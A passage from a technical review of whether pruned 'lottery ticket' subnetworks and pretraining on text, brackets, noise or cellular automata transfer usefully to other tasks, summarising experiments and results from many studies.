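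If tickets transfer because they contain general paths, tickets from different tasks should keep many of the same weights. Paganini and Forde (2020), in *Bespoke vs. Prêt-à-Porter Lottery Tickets*, pruned identical copies of a network on different image collections. Tickets generally remained competitive on collections other than their own, but their masks were largely different. When about 1 per cent of the weights were left in LeNet, a small image classifier, any two tickets shared only 6 to 10 per cent of them. Unrelated masks would share about 1 per cent, so the overlap was greater than chance. But it may partly reflect the copies' identical starting weights, since a weight that starts large is more likely to survive magnitude pruning on any task.

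Paganini and Forde then built a new ticket from only the weights that had survived pruning on all five tasks in a set. Each task's mask had kept 64 per cent of the weights, so five unrelated masks would have had about $0.64^5$, or 11 per cent, of the weights in common. The new ticket was similar in size to single-task tickets that kept 15 to 25 per cent, and it generally trained about as well as they did. We would expect this if the tasks shared paths, but to attribute the ticket's success to those paths, we would also need to know that a random mask with the same layer proportions does worse.

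### Masks found on noise

In some cases, a mask found on a meaningless task is still useful. Su, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, scrambled the pixels of every CIFAR-10 image, assigned random labels and used this data to find a mask. They then rewound the surviving weights and trained the subnetwork on the real images. It did as well as one found using those images. Shuffling the mask within each layer made no difference either.

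Su and colleagues therefore stopped searching for masks. They used a simple rule to set the proportion of weights to keep in each layer, then deleted the rest at random. With 5 per cent of VGG-19's weights left, these random tickets reached 93.42 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Lottery tickets of the same size reached 93.39 per cent, and the full network 93.70 per cent.

This makes a successful transfer much less informative. If a mask found on noise works on CIFAR-10, then the success of a CIFAR-100 mask on CIFAR-10 is not evidence that the two tasks share paths.

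In *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) tested four methods that choose a mask before training. For all four, shuffling the masks within layers or drawing new starting weights left accuracy unchanged or improved it. Shuffling did reduce accuracy when the masks came from magnitude pruning after training. Three of the early methods also became sensitive to shuffling when applied after some training. The information about which individual weights to keep therefore seems to appear during training, which counts against the candidates claim.

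Su and colleagues use a similar point to explain why shuffling within layers did some harm in Morcos and colleagues' experiments, where the tickets started from partly trained weights. Frankle and Carbin's small networks are an exception, since their tickets did worse with fresh weights even though the original weights were also untrained.

Tickets may also succeed because training takes them back to the solution they came from. Maene and colleagues found signs of this, and *Universality of Winning Tickets* (Redman, Chen and colleagues, 2022) cites work by Evci and colleagues in support of a similar view. If so, a ticket should help on a new task only as much as the old solution would.

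### Subnetworks of pretrained networks

Later studies start from pretrained weights. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks*, Chen, Frankle and colleagues (2020) pruned BERT while training it on a task, and reset the surviving weights to their pretrained values after each round of pruning. They did this for ten language tasks and for BERT's pretraining task, filling in missing words.

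The ticket from the pretraining task, with 70 per cent of its weights deleted, did as well on every other task as that task's own ticket. Chen and colleagues call it universal, although some tasks' own tickets fall short of the full BERT at this size, so matching them is a slightly lower standard than matching the full model. Tickets from single tasks transferred unevenly. Only three of the eleven sources produced tickets that transferred to more than two other tasks, although seven did so to at least half of the others if a loss of up to 2.5 percentage points is allowed. Tasks with more training examples tended to produce better tickets. The ticket from MNLI, a sentence-inference task with 393,000 examples, transferred to four other tasks, while the ticket from a task with 640 examples transferred to none. Similarity between tasks had no visible effect on transfer.

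Chen and colleagues also deleted the smallest pretrained weights without any further training to decide which to keep. The resulting subnetwork transferred about as well as the best single-task ticket, which came from SQuAD, a set of questions about passages of text. This is a problem for the transfer claim, because training on a task to select the weights produced a subnetwork no more general than pruning without that training did. The single-task masks also resembled one another more than they resembled the pretraining mask, yet the pretraining mask transferred best.

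*Playing Lottery Tickets with Vision and Language* (Gan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports similar experiments on UNITER, a transformer that takes images and text together. On average, its pretraining ticket kept 98 per cent of the full network's accuracy with 60 per cent of the weights deleted, and 96 per cent with 70 per cent deleted. The loss was larger on VCR, a set of commonsense questions about pictures, where deleting 70 per cent of the weights lowered the score from 54.4 to 47.5. Tickets from single tasks also transferred fairly well, which Gan and colleagues take as a sign that the tasks share some essential knowledge.

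*The Lottery Tickets Hypothesis for Supervised and Self-supervised Pre-training in Computer Vision* (Chen, Frankle and colleagues, 2020) applied the same approach to image classifiers and found tickets in ResNet-50 after three kinds of pretraining on ImageNet. All three tickets matched the full pretrained network on five classification tasks with at least 59 per cent of the weights deleted. The lowest limit was for a set of computer-generated images, and on the other four tasks more than 86 per cent of the weights could be deleted. Outlining objects in photographs was harder, and one ticket could lose only 36 per cent before it performed worse than the full network.

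These three studies show that a fraction of a pretrained network's weights can provide most of the benefit of pretraining. They don't show that the mask is general on its own, because the weights it keeps were already trained on a lot of varied data. The table shows the effect of changing either the mask or the weights. All scores are for the task on which the ticket was found. "Other weights" are random weights for BERT and, for UNITER, the BERT weights from which its own pretraining began.

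| Network and task | Weights deleted | Full network | Ticket | Random mask, pretrained weights | Ticket's mask, other weights | Ticket's mask, shuffled pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MNLI | 70% | 82.4 | 82.6 | 67.5 | 61.0 | 70.1 |
| BERT, SQuAD | 40% | 88.1 | 87.7 | 31.8 | 18.6 | 24.2 |
| UNITER, questions about pictures (VQA) | 70% | 70.6 | 70.0 | 60.5 | 68.0 | 60.5 |
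| UNITER, VCR | 50% | 54.4 | 53.2 | 25.4 | 50.4 | 6.3 |

In BERT, the mask is of little use without the pretrained weights. UNITER's mask works almost as well with BERT's weights on these two tasks, perhaps because UNITER inherited some of its structure from BERT. But on a task that involves comparing pairs of pictures, the same swap lowered the score from 76.3 to 54.2, close to the 52.4 with a random mask.

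An experiment in the vision study separates the effect of the mask from that of pretraining more clearly. Chen and colleagues pruned ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and compared the ticket's mask with random masks and with its complement, which keeps only the weights the ticket deletes. The ticket's mask did much better than the others when they started from pretrained weights, but all the masks did about equally well when they started from random weights or from weights 5 per cent of the way through training.

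The choice of mask therefore matters when the weights already contain structure that a bad mask would destroy. Under random masks, pretrained weights did better than random weights only until about two thirds of the weights had been removed. These results are compatible with a version of the transfer claim in which pretraining builds useful paths and a good mask preserves them, but they do not support the candidates claim.

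### Universal tickets in theory

Redman and colleagues cite a proof by Burkholz and colleagues (2022) that universal tickets exist. The theorems about random networks already make this plausible. Suppose that a small network takes a number $x$ between −1 and 1 and outputs close approximations to $1$, $x$, $x^2$ and $x^3$. By the result of Pensia and colleagues, a wide enough random network almost certainly contains a close copy of it. If we add a new output layer that forms a weighted sum

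$$a+bx+cx^2+dx^3$$

we can approximate any cubic function by training only $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. One subnetwork then serves infinitely many tasks.

This argument assumes that we fix the family of tasks in advance, limit the size of the inputs and output weights, and train a new output layer for each task. The subnetwork may be useless for functions outside the family, such as one that jumps up and down many times between −1 and 1.

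The argument also doesn't show that pruning on a single task would find the universal subnetwork. If the source task is to output $x^2$, the path that computes $x^3$ contributes nothing, so pruning would probably delete it. A universal ticket is therefore more likely to come from a source task that uses the whole family, which may be why broad pretraining tasks produce the best tickets.

Redman and colleagues use the renormalisation group, a method from physics, to try to explain which networks can exchange tickets. Physicists use it to repeatedly average over the small details of a system and see which of its properties continue to matter. This explains why very different materials can behave alike near a phase transition, such as a magnet losing its magnetism at a certain temperature.

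Redman and colleagues show that repeated magnitude pruning meets the formal definition of such a procedure. Each round changes the weights, and the changes grow in some directions of parameter space and shrink in others. Two networks with the same growing directions should be able to exchange tickets, though networks with different ones might too. The ResNet-50 and BERT models that Chen and colleagues studied fit this account. But Chen and colleagues had already shown that those models' tickets transferred, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

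### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies disagree about how much the individual weights in a mask matter, even on a single task. *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that winning tickets did best overall. But for ResNet-18 and VGG-11, shuffling the mask within layers and drawing new weights gave accuracy comparable to that of the winning tickets, so the proportion of weights kept in each layer seems crucial.

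*Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) reports a clearer advantage from keeping particular weights. On CIFAR-10, its tickets consistently beat versions with shuffled masks or new weights, especially when few weights remained. The share of weights it kept in each layer was similar to that of other methods, so the advantage probably came from its choice of individual weights. This suggests that the random tickets of Su and colleagues did so well partly because earlier methods were poor at choosing weights. However, the comparison used only CIFAR-10, so it doesn't show whether a mask that fits one task more precisely transfers better or worse to another.

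The signs of the weights might also transfer between tasks. *Find A Winning Sign* takes the mask of a trained subnetwork and the sign of each surviving weight, and applies both to a network with new random weights. With a suitable training method, the new network can come close to the accuracy of the full trained one. This doesn't support the candidates claim, because the signs are taken after training and so carry information the network learned. The signs would still be useful for testing the transfer claim, because moving them between tasks would leave out the sizes of the trained weights. The paper leaves that experiment to future work.

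*Double-Scoring* (2026) includes an informal observation about masks trained for different medical tasks on the same frozen network. The mask for diagnosing breast cancer from ultrasound overlapped heavily with the mask for classifying skin lesions, and less with the mask for retinal disease. The paper summarizes this as "similar tasks, similar masks". The overlap may indicate shared paths, but it does not measure transfer. In BERT, the mask that transferred best was the one that least resembled the others.

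*Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) describes a method for more recent language models. The method learns which parts of a Llama-3 model with 1 billion weights correspond to which parts of one with 3 billion, and uses this to predict circuits in the larger model. Correspondences learned on one task often worked for other tasks, and did not always work best on the task they were learned on. This suggests the two models share some organisation across tasks. But both models had finished training, and the method does not retrain a circuit on a new task, so it tests the transfer claim only indirectly.

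The best evidence for transfer comes from networks already trained on broad data, and even those tests covered a limited range of tasks. Morcos and colleagues warned that they had studied only the classification of natural images, and the BERT study transferred tickets only between language tasks. A stronger test would apply a mask from one task to weights from before any training, then train the subnetwork on an unrelated task. If it learned faster than both a subnetwork with the mask shuffled within layers and one with a mask found on noise, the paths that survived pruning would be the likely reason.

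## Transfer between unlike kinds of data

In two of the experiments that Numendil's post draws on, transformers trained on English text went on to learn tasks with photographs, proteins and simulated robots, a much larger change in data than from one image collection to another. Other researchers have since repeated both experiments with stronger baselines or simpler pretraining data, and the results look rather different.

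### A frozen language model on images and proteins

Lu and colleagues took a 12-layer version of GPT-2 with about 124 million weights and froze its attention layers, which carry information between positions in a sequence, and its feedforward layers, which process each position separately. They trained only the input and output layers, the position encodings, and the layer-normalisation parameters, which raise or lower each unit's activity. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, the trained parts made up less than 0.1 per cent of the weights. None of these parts can move information between positions, so the network had to combine the pieces of a photograph through connections it had learned from text.

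Two of the seven tasks used strings of bits, which the network had to recall or compare. In ListOps, the network had to compute the result of nested operations on lists of digits, such as taking the maximum of a list that contains the minimum of another. Three tasks used images: MNIST, CIFAR-10 in small patches, and CIFAR-10 as a sequence of 1,024 single grey pixels. The last task was to predict a protein's fold from its amino acids.

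The frozen network roughly matched transformers trained from scratch: 38.4 per cent against 38 on ListOps, 38.6 against 42 on images read one pixel at a time, and 12.7 against 9 on proteins. But these three from-scratch figures came from other papers, and two of them were for networks with only three layers.

A cleaner comparison keeps the weights frozen and changes only their values. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. All five versions solved the bit-comparison task.

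| Frozen weights | Bit recall | ListOps | MNIST | CIFAR-10, patches | CIFAR-10, pixels | Proteins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, usual scale | 75.8 | 34.3 | 91.7 | 61.7 | 36.1 | 9.3 |
| Random, with the text-trained mean and spread in each layer | 100 | 37.4 | 97.2 | 56.5 | 33.1 | 11.0 |
| Trained on bit recall | 100 | 35.4 | 97.8 | 62.6 | 36.7 | 7.8 |
| Trained on images | 100 | 37.4 | 97.8 | 72.5 | 43.0 | 7.5 |
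| Trained on text | 100 | 38.4 | 98.0 | 68.2 | 38.6 | 12.7 |

Text-trained weights did better than ordinary random ones on every task in the table. They also reached their final accuracy in fewer steps on five of the seven tasks, and on bit comparison they needed only one-fortieth as many. But random weights with the same mean and spread as the text-trained ones recovered the whole gain on bit recall, 87 per cent of it on MNIST, about three quarters on ListOps and half on proteins. On both versions of CIFAR-10 they did worse than ordinary random weights. The scale of the weights seems to explain much of the transfer on some tasks and none of it on others. Lu and colleagues concluded that a simple change of starting weights can't recover the benefit, but said that better schemes might.

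An experiment with shallower networks gives better evidence that the frozen weights compute something useful. With only the first two layers, the text-trained network scored 36 per cent on ListOps and the random network scored 16 per cent. With six layers, they scored 38 and 35 per cent. Random attention layers can evidently also combine information from different positions, but they need more depth to do so.

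Training the layer-normalisation parameters resembles pruning because they can turn a unit almost off, which is like choosing a soft mask over fixed paths. Keeping them fixed lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 6.7 points with both text-trained and random weights, so the advantage of text training didn't depend on this kind of selection.

Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, repeated four of the tasks. Lu and colleagues had used a single learning rate, 0.001, for almost everything, which turned out to be just below the point at which training the whole network collapses. Rothermel and colleagues tried rates from one millionth to one hundredth, chose the best on separate validation data and averaged three runs. They also repaired ListOps, because the original code cut long problems short and dropped the closing brackets, which made many of them impossible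 to solve. These are their accuracies in per cent.

| Network | ListOps | MNIST | CIFAR-10, patches | CIFAR-10, pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, frozen | 38.9 | 98.0 | 61.8 | 44.2 |
| Text-trained, frozen | 46.1 | 98.5 | 66.3 | 54.7 |
| Random, all weights trained | 57.6 | 98.7 | 77.8 | 62.0 |
| Text-trained, all weights trained | 56.3 | 99.0 | 77.7 | 67.8 |

Freezing is now worse than training all the weights on every task, so its apparent success came from the learning rate. But pretraining on text still helps. Frozen text-trained weights beat frozen random ones on every task, and when all the weights were trained, pretraining on text added almost six points on the single-pixel task and a little on MNIST.

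On ListOps and CIFAR-10 in patches, however, pretraining made no clear difference once every weight could change. Ordinary training from random weights could build whatever the text-trained weights contributed there. On three of the four tasks, pretraining did reduce the number of training steps needed to match the frozen text-trained network's accuracy. The exception was ListOps, which is odd if a general ability to handle structure is transferring, since nested lists look more like language than photographs do.

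### Wikipedia and robot control

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns only from recordings of earlier attempts. The Decision Transformer treats each recording as a sequence with three items at each step: the reward still to come, the robot's state and the action taken. It learns to predict the actions. To use it, engineers enter a high target reward and have the robot carry out the predicted actions.

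Reid and colleagues pretrained a small three-layer transformer on about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia, then fine-tuned it on recordings of simulated robots. The table shows how long each network took to come close to its best score on one set of recordings per robot.

| Robot | Decision Transformer, no pretraining | Small network, Wikipedia | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 3 h 14 min | 43 min | 1 h 27 min |
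| Half-cheetah | 3 h 23 min | 48 min | 1 h 32 min |
| Hopper | 2 h 47 min | 36 min | 1 h 2 min |

The small network was 4.2 to 4.6 times faster on these tasks than the network without pretraining, within the three-to-six range that Reid and colleagues report. GPT-2 was more than twice as fast as the network without pretraining, despite being 144 times its size. Average scores over nine sets of recordings also rose, from 74.7 without pretraining to 78.3 with the small network and 80.1 with GPT-2, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert.

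These times don't isolate the effect of pretraining, because Reid and colleagues timed their own code for the pretrained networks and another group's code for the baseline. They also left out the six hours they spent pretraining the small network, which is longer than training from scratch took for any of the three robots.

Two further results limit what the text-trained weights could have contributed. Freezing them lowered the hopper's score from 82.1 to 57.7, so they needed further training to reach the higher score. A similar transformer pretrained on images, one pixel at a time, averaged only 3.7. Reid and colleagues suggest that text and robot recordings both have a natural order in time, whereas an image has to be forced into a sequence.

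*Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests whether language matters. It replaces Wikipedia with sequences from a Markov chain, a random process in which each state depends only on the one before. The chain has 100 states and random transition probabilities, so the data contain no grammar, no meaning and nothing about robots. The study does 20 runs on each of 12 sets of recordings and averages scores from the end of training.

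| Pretraining data | Pretraining updates | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 67.7 |
| Wikipedia | 80,000 | 69.9 |
| Markov chain | 1,000 | 70.5 |
| Markov chain | 20,000 | 73.6 |
| Markov chain in which each state depends on the last five | 20,000 | 71.8 |
| Independent random states | 20,000 | 71.3 |

Pretraining on Wikipedia raised the average score by 2.2 points but lowered the score on four of the 12 datasets. Pretraining on Markov chain data helped more, with a quarter of the updates. Making the chain's states depend on a longer history did not help further. A chain with 1,000 states scored 74.0, about the same as one with 100 states, while one with 100,000 states scored 72.4.

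The result for independent random states is the strongest evidence against the idea that useful paths transfer. Each state is equally likely whatever came before, so the best possible prediction gives every state a probability of 1 per cent at every position. A network trained on such data can learn only to ignore its input. One could call this pruning, since training has to suppress the random influence of earlier positions on the output, but it would leave no useful path to help the robot.

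The paper reports the same pattern in a reinforcement-learning method that uses plain feedforward networks, which have no attention layers to transfer. Pretraining those networks on random simulated worlds raised the average from 78.0 to 84.9, and pretraining on pure noise raised it to 83.7. The paper describes feature transfer as unlikely and suggests that pretraining may make later optimisation smoother. This explanation is a guess, but the noise results show that a gain in reinforcement learning after pretraining on text needn't involve anything learned from text.

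### Training on brackets before text

Artificial data can also help a network learn language. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, trained transformers briefly on strings of symbols that follow simple rules and then on ordinary English, a procedure they call pre-pretraining. They compared four artificial languages.

| Language | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Dyck | One type of bracket, correctly nested | `((()))` |
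| *k*-Dyck | Several types, correctly nested | `([{}])` |
| *k*-Shuffle Dyck | Several types, each balanced, but allowed to cross | `([{])}` |
| Copy | Any string followed by itself | `123123` |

They expected a language to help if it has hierarchical structure, as English does, and if transformers can learn its rule well enough to apply it to longer strings. Shuffle Dyck meets both conditions. To check a string, a network needs only one counter for each type of bracket, which goes up at every opening bracket of that type and down at every closing one. The string is valid if no counter falls below zero and all of them end at zero. Ordinary *k*-Dyck is harder because a network must match each closing bracket with a particular earlier one. The string `([)]`, for example, balances every counter but isn't correctly nested.

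Hu and colleagues pre-pretrained a transformer with 160 million weights on each language, then trained it for 10,000 steps on about 665 million tokens of web text. Shuffle Dyck did best, followed by *k*-Dyck, and both lowered the loss on English more than the same amount of extra English did. Copying didn't help at any length of training. Strings of random digits left the network worse at English than no pre-pretraining did, whereas noise helped the simulated robots.

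The benefit depended on stopping the bracket training early. Shuffle Dyck worked best after 500 steps, the shortest time tested, and *k*-Dyck after about 1,000. Longer training led to a higher loss on English. This doesn't fit the pruning hypothesis well, because if training on brackets mainly removed unhelpful paths, more of it should have left a cleaner set of general ones. It seems more likely that the network first learned something widely useful and then became too specialised in brackets.

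To test whether the rule itself mattered, Hu and colleagues made three imitation bracket datasets that matched Shuffle Dyck's frequencies of single symbols, pairs or triples but didn't follow its rule. All three helped less than Shuffle Dyck, though imitations that matched longer sequences helped more. Simple statistics therefore explain at most part of the benefit.

In the largest experiment, a transformer with a billion weights trained on 1.63 billion tokens of English. When trained on brackets first, the model reached the same loss after 1.10 billion tokens in total, 33 per cent fewer. Only about 30 million of these were brackets, so each bracket token replaced roughly 17 tokens of English. Training on brackets first also improved the model's score on BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical version of it.

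### What happened to the bracket heads

Hu and colleagues suspected that the network keeps using a subnetwork it formed while learning brackets. They tested this by pruning the network with the method Bhaskar and colleagues had developed to find the heuristic core in BERT.

1. Train the network on Shuffle Dyck.
2. Search for a mask that removes half the attention heads while keeping the loss on brackets low.
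3. Return to the full network and train it on English.
4. Apply the mask from step 2 to the network that has now learned English, replacing each removed head's output with its average.
5. Compare the result with the complement, which keeps only the heads the mask removes, and with random masks that keep the same number of heads.

The heads chosen on brackets did much better at English than either the remaining heads or the random selections. They didn't match the full network, so the other heads had also become useful. The bracket heads seem to have handled mostly sentence structure, since removing the other half of the heads hurt BLiMP scores on word structure (morphology) much more than scores on syntax and meaning.

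The full network nevertheless did better on morphology when it was trained on brackets first. The bracket heads can't have done this alone, since they perform poorly on morphology by themselves. Perhaps the network had more capacity left for word forms because it had less to learn about structure. But bracket training also lowered scores on some individual BLiMP tests.

This is the most direct evidence for transfer between unlike kinds of data, because it follows particular parts of a network from one task to another. It supports only part of the pruning hypothesis, though, because training did not remove any heads. Hu and colleagues removed them after training had finished. The test also doesn't show whether the bracket heads existed in rough form before training. They might have become important in the same way as the shared paths in the neural race, by already being strong when training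 on English began.

A simpler possibility is that some heads are important in any transformer because of their position or random starting weights. To check, one could apply the bracket mask to a network that started from the same random weights but was trained on English without any bracket training. If the mask still beat random masks, bracket training would not be what made those heads important.

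### Later tests with brackets and cellular automata

The 33 per cent saving has not held up everywhere. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) tests both bracket languages on six models with 253 to 884 million weights, two tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) and several human languages. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* that in these tests the gain appeared under the original conditions but not consistently across model sizes, tokenizers and languages. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) concludes that some benefit remains at larger scale, but that it isn't the head start in grammar that Hu and colleagues had favoured as the explanation.

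In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) used data from neural cellular automata, which contains no brackets or words. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change together, each following a rule based on its neighbours. In a neural one, a small network with random weights sets the rule. They ran many such automata, kept the runs whose complexity was in a chosen range, and turned the successive grids into sequences of tokens. Since the rule differs from one run to the next, a transformer can predict the next grid only by working out the rule from the earlier ones. Models with 400 million to 3 billion weights that trained first on 164 million tokens of this data did up to 6 per cent better at language modelling and learned up to 1.6 times faster. The automaton data also helped more than 1.6 billion tokens of extra natural text did.

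Stern and colleagues reproduced one of these experiments with a model of 400 million weights and about 9 billion tokens of text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between. Automaton training lowered perplexity by 5.4 per cent. Without automata, reducing the standard deviation of the random starting embeddings from 1 to 0.02 lowered it by 9.0 per cent from the same baseline. Adding automaton training to the new setting made no further difference.

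A plausible reason is the way a transformer combines its layers' outputs. Each layer adds its output to a running total that starts as the token's embedding, and the next layer receives a rescaled copy of that total. If a layer's output has size 0.1 and is at right angles to an embedding of size 1, it turns the total by less than six degrees, so later layers receive almost the same signal as before. If the embedding has size 0.02, the same output makes up nearly all of the total. Training on automata could help by enlarging the layers' weights until their outputs noticeably change the total. Smaller embeddings have the same effect without extra training.

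Stern and colleagues then gave each method its best choice of starting weights in a 336-million-weight model. Training first on brackets and automata still helped when only 50 or 100 million tokens of text followed, but the advantage was gone by a billion tokens. The benefit at small amounts of text is the strongest remaining evidence for artificial data, because it holds up against a well-tuned baseline, though language models normally train on far more text.

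Training on artificial data also used computation that could have gone to text. When Stern and colleagues held the total amount of computation fixed, artificial data never gave a lower loss on text. Even when only 100 million tokens of text were available, repeating them worked better than adding brackets or automata. The result was the same for a model with 881 million weights trained on 50 billion tokens, 1 per cent of which were brackets or automata. Most scores on standard tests followed the same pattern. The few gains came at the smallest compute budgets, and at one of those budgets extra natural text did about as well.

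The earlier studies reported that artificial data beat extra text, which may be partly because of how they set up the comparison. In those studies, models trained on the extra text in a separate phase, after which the optimiser and learning rate were restarted. Stern and colleagues found that this restart made the text baseline worse, so they ran the baseline as one continuous phase.

As soon as training on text began, the model got worse at predicting brackets and automata, and also computer code when code had been the first phase. Stern and colleagues take this as a sign that later training overwrites what the first phase taught. When they instead made the same data 5 per cent of every batch, the model kept getting better at predicting it, but there was no significant gain on text.

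The bracket heads may still work after the network forgets the bracket task. A head that tracks open brackets could go on tracking open clauses even if the network can no longer turn its output into the right closing bracket. These findings are therefore compatible with the pruning test by Hu and colleagues, but they weaken the idea that training on one task leaves behind a stable set of general paths. They also show that a network can keep using part of what it learned with little benefit, since a network trained on text from the start catches up.

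### Scale, copied patterns and learned operations

Three explanations compete with pruning for these results, and each predicts that a different control will reproduce the benefit.

If transfer comes from well-scaled starting weights, random weights with the same mean and spread should do as well as pretrained ones. They did on bit recall, and nearly did on MNIST. The noise experiments with simulated robots and the change of embeddings by Stern and colleagues also support this explanation, as does the finding in *Transfusion* that the scale of the weights alone can speed up learning. But scale doesn't easily explain why real brackets beat imitations with the same frequencies. That would require each kind of data to leave the weights at a different scale, and the scale to improve as the imitation gets closer to real brackets. Shuffling the weights within each layer after bracket training,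 as in *Transfusion*, would test this.

A second possibility is that pretraining produces a few simple attention patterns that suit almost any sequence. An attention head decides how much position $i$ should draw from position $j$ by computing a score

$$s_{ij}=x_i^{\top}A\,x_j$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the lists of numbers at the two positions and $A$ is a table of weights. If $A$ is random, the scores have little to do with whether the two positions hold similar things. If $A$ is close to the identity, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, each position draws most from positions that resemble it.

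Suppose that a head looks at ten positions, one of which matches, and that the match scores 3 and the others 0. A head turns scores into shares by raising $e$ to each score and dividing by the total, so the match receives

$$\frac{e^{3}}{e^{3}+9}\approx 0.69$$

of the attention, where equal shares would give it 0.1. Engineers can write such patterns into an untrained network by hand, which is called mimetic initialisation because it mimics what trained networks look like. If a network prepared this way learned as fast as a pretrained one, the benefit would come from a known pattern that nobody had selected from among many candidates. This differs from the explanation by scale because shuffling the weights would destroy the pattern.

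The third explanation is that the network learns an operation it can reuse, such as copying, looking something up or keeping count. This keeps the claim about transfer but drops the claim about removal, because training builds the operation. The success of Shuffle Dyck fits this explanation, since its rule requires keeping several counts at once. So does the experiment in which two text-trained layers performed as well as about six random ones. But the evidence on copying is mostly negative. The copy language didn't help with English, and the frozen network that Lu and colleagues had trained on bit recall, which also requires copying, did worse on proteins than one with random weights.

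None of the three explanations fits every case. A network can't learn an operation from noise, so something like scale must explain why noise helped the robots. Pretraining on random strings made English harder to learn, so pretraining on arbitrary data doesn't always improve the weights. The pruning explanation has the same difficulty and makes fewer definite predictions.

### Which layers carry the benefit

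*Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) tests which parts of a transformer carry the benefit of pretraining on data generated by simple rules or procedures. It compares starting the next task with the whole pretrained network, only its attention layers, or only its feedforward layers, with random weights everywhere else. The attention layers carried the benefit most consistently. In some cases the feedforward layers seemed to hold only what was specific to the first task.

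*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that which layers are best to transfer depends on the second task. Transferring only the attention layers worked best for computer code, while transferring only the feedforward layers worked best for natural language. Because the feedforward layers alone did better on natural language than the whole network, pretraining on procedures must also have left something in the attention layers that interfered with learning English.

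The same paper also combines attention layers from a network pretrained on one simple procedure with feedforward layers from a separate network pretrained on cellular automata. On four algorithmic tasks, the combination scored 94.4, 80.3, 82.9 and 99.4, compared with 11.3, 59.1, 76.4 and 82.7 without pretraining. The third difference is small relative to the variation between runs, but the first is far too large to be due to chance.

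These transplants are hard to reconcile with a literal version of the pruning hypothesis. Most paths through a transformer pass through both attention and feedforward layers, so replacing either kind with random weights, or with weights from another network, cuts those paths. If the benefit depended on whole paths that had survived training, it should have disappeared. Some paths would remain intact, because a transformer's layers add to a running total and a path can skip the feedforward layers entirely. Those paths could explain the cases where attention layers carry the benefit. They can't explain the natural language result, where transplanting only the feedforward layers worked best, because feedforward layers can't move information between positions and had to rely on attention layers that started from random weights.

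## When losing paths makes a network less general

A path that is useless for the training task may be necessary for the next one, as in the three-path example. The transfer claim therefore holds only if the paths that training suppresses are mostly useless for later tasks too.

### Better classification, worse transfer

In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers on ImageNet with nine loss functions. The usual choice is softmax cross-entropy, which penalises a network for giving the correct class a low probability. Seven of the eight alternatives gave significantly higher accuracy on ImageNet. The researchers then froze the networks and used their features, the values in the last layer before the output, to train linear classifiers on eight other image collections. Softmax cross-entropy did best on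 most of these collections.

The table gives accuracy in per cent for five of the nine losses.

| Loss | ImageNet | Class separation | Food | CIFAR-100 | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 77.0 | 0.35 | 74.6 | 76.9 | 60.3 |
| Sigmoid (a yes-or-no question for each class) | 77.9 | 0.43 | 73.4 | 75.7 | 56.1 |
| Softmax with a penalty on large outputs | 77.7 | 0.60 | 68.1 | 72.3 | 48.3 |
| Cosine softmax (ignores the length of the feature list) | 77.9 | 0.64 | 62.0 | 71.3 | 36.7 |
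| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.85 | 39.8 | 56.3 | 15.3 |

Class separation measures how tightly a network groups images of the same class. The distance between two images is one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists of features. If $\bar d_{\text{within}}$ is the average distance between images of the same class and $\bar d_{\text{total}}$ the average over all images, then class separation is

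$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}}$$

Suppose two large classes are equal in size, and images from different classes are always 1 apart. If images of the same class are 0.5 apart on average, the overall average distance is 0.75 and $R^2$ is 0.33. If training shrinks the average distance within each class to 0.1, the overall average falls to 0.55 and $R^2$ rises to 0.82.

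A network with high class separation has discarded most of the differences between members of a class. ImageNet classification doesn't require those differences, but another task may. Kornblith and colleagues confirmed the pattern by varying only the temperature setting of cosine softmax. Raising the temperature from 0.04 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at 77.6 per cent, while class separation rose from 0.56 to 0.77 and accuracy on cars fell from 45.1 to 25.7 per cent.

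One exception was a collection of cats and dogs, where features with slightly higher class separation did a little better. Of its 37 breeds, 25 are also ImageNet classes. Highly separated features were also better for relearning the ImageNet classes from a small set of images. Kornblith and colleagues conclude that such features are overfitted to the pretraining classes rather than to the individual images.

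This is a limited problem for the transfer claim. When Kornblith and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights, the choice of loss made little difference, with average accuracy between 85.1 and 86.4 per cent. The losses had produced different features only in roughly the last third of the network, and fine-tuning changes those layers a great deal anyway. The earlier layers had apparently kept the detail that was lost in the later ones.

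### A fast feature can starve a slow one

Training can also leave a useful path undeveloped because another path removes the error first. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduces the term "gradient starvation" for this and describes how common features slow the learning of rarer ones.

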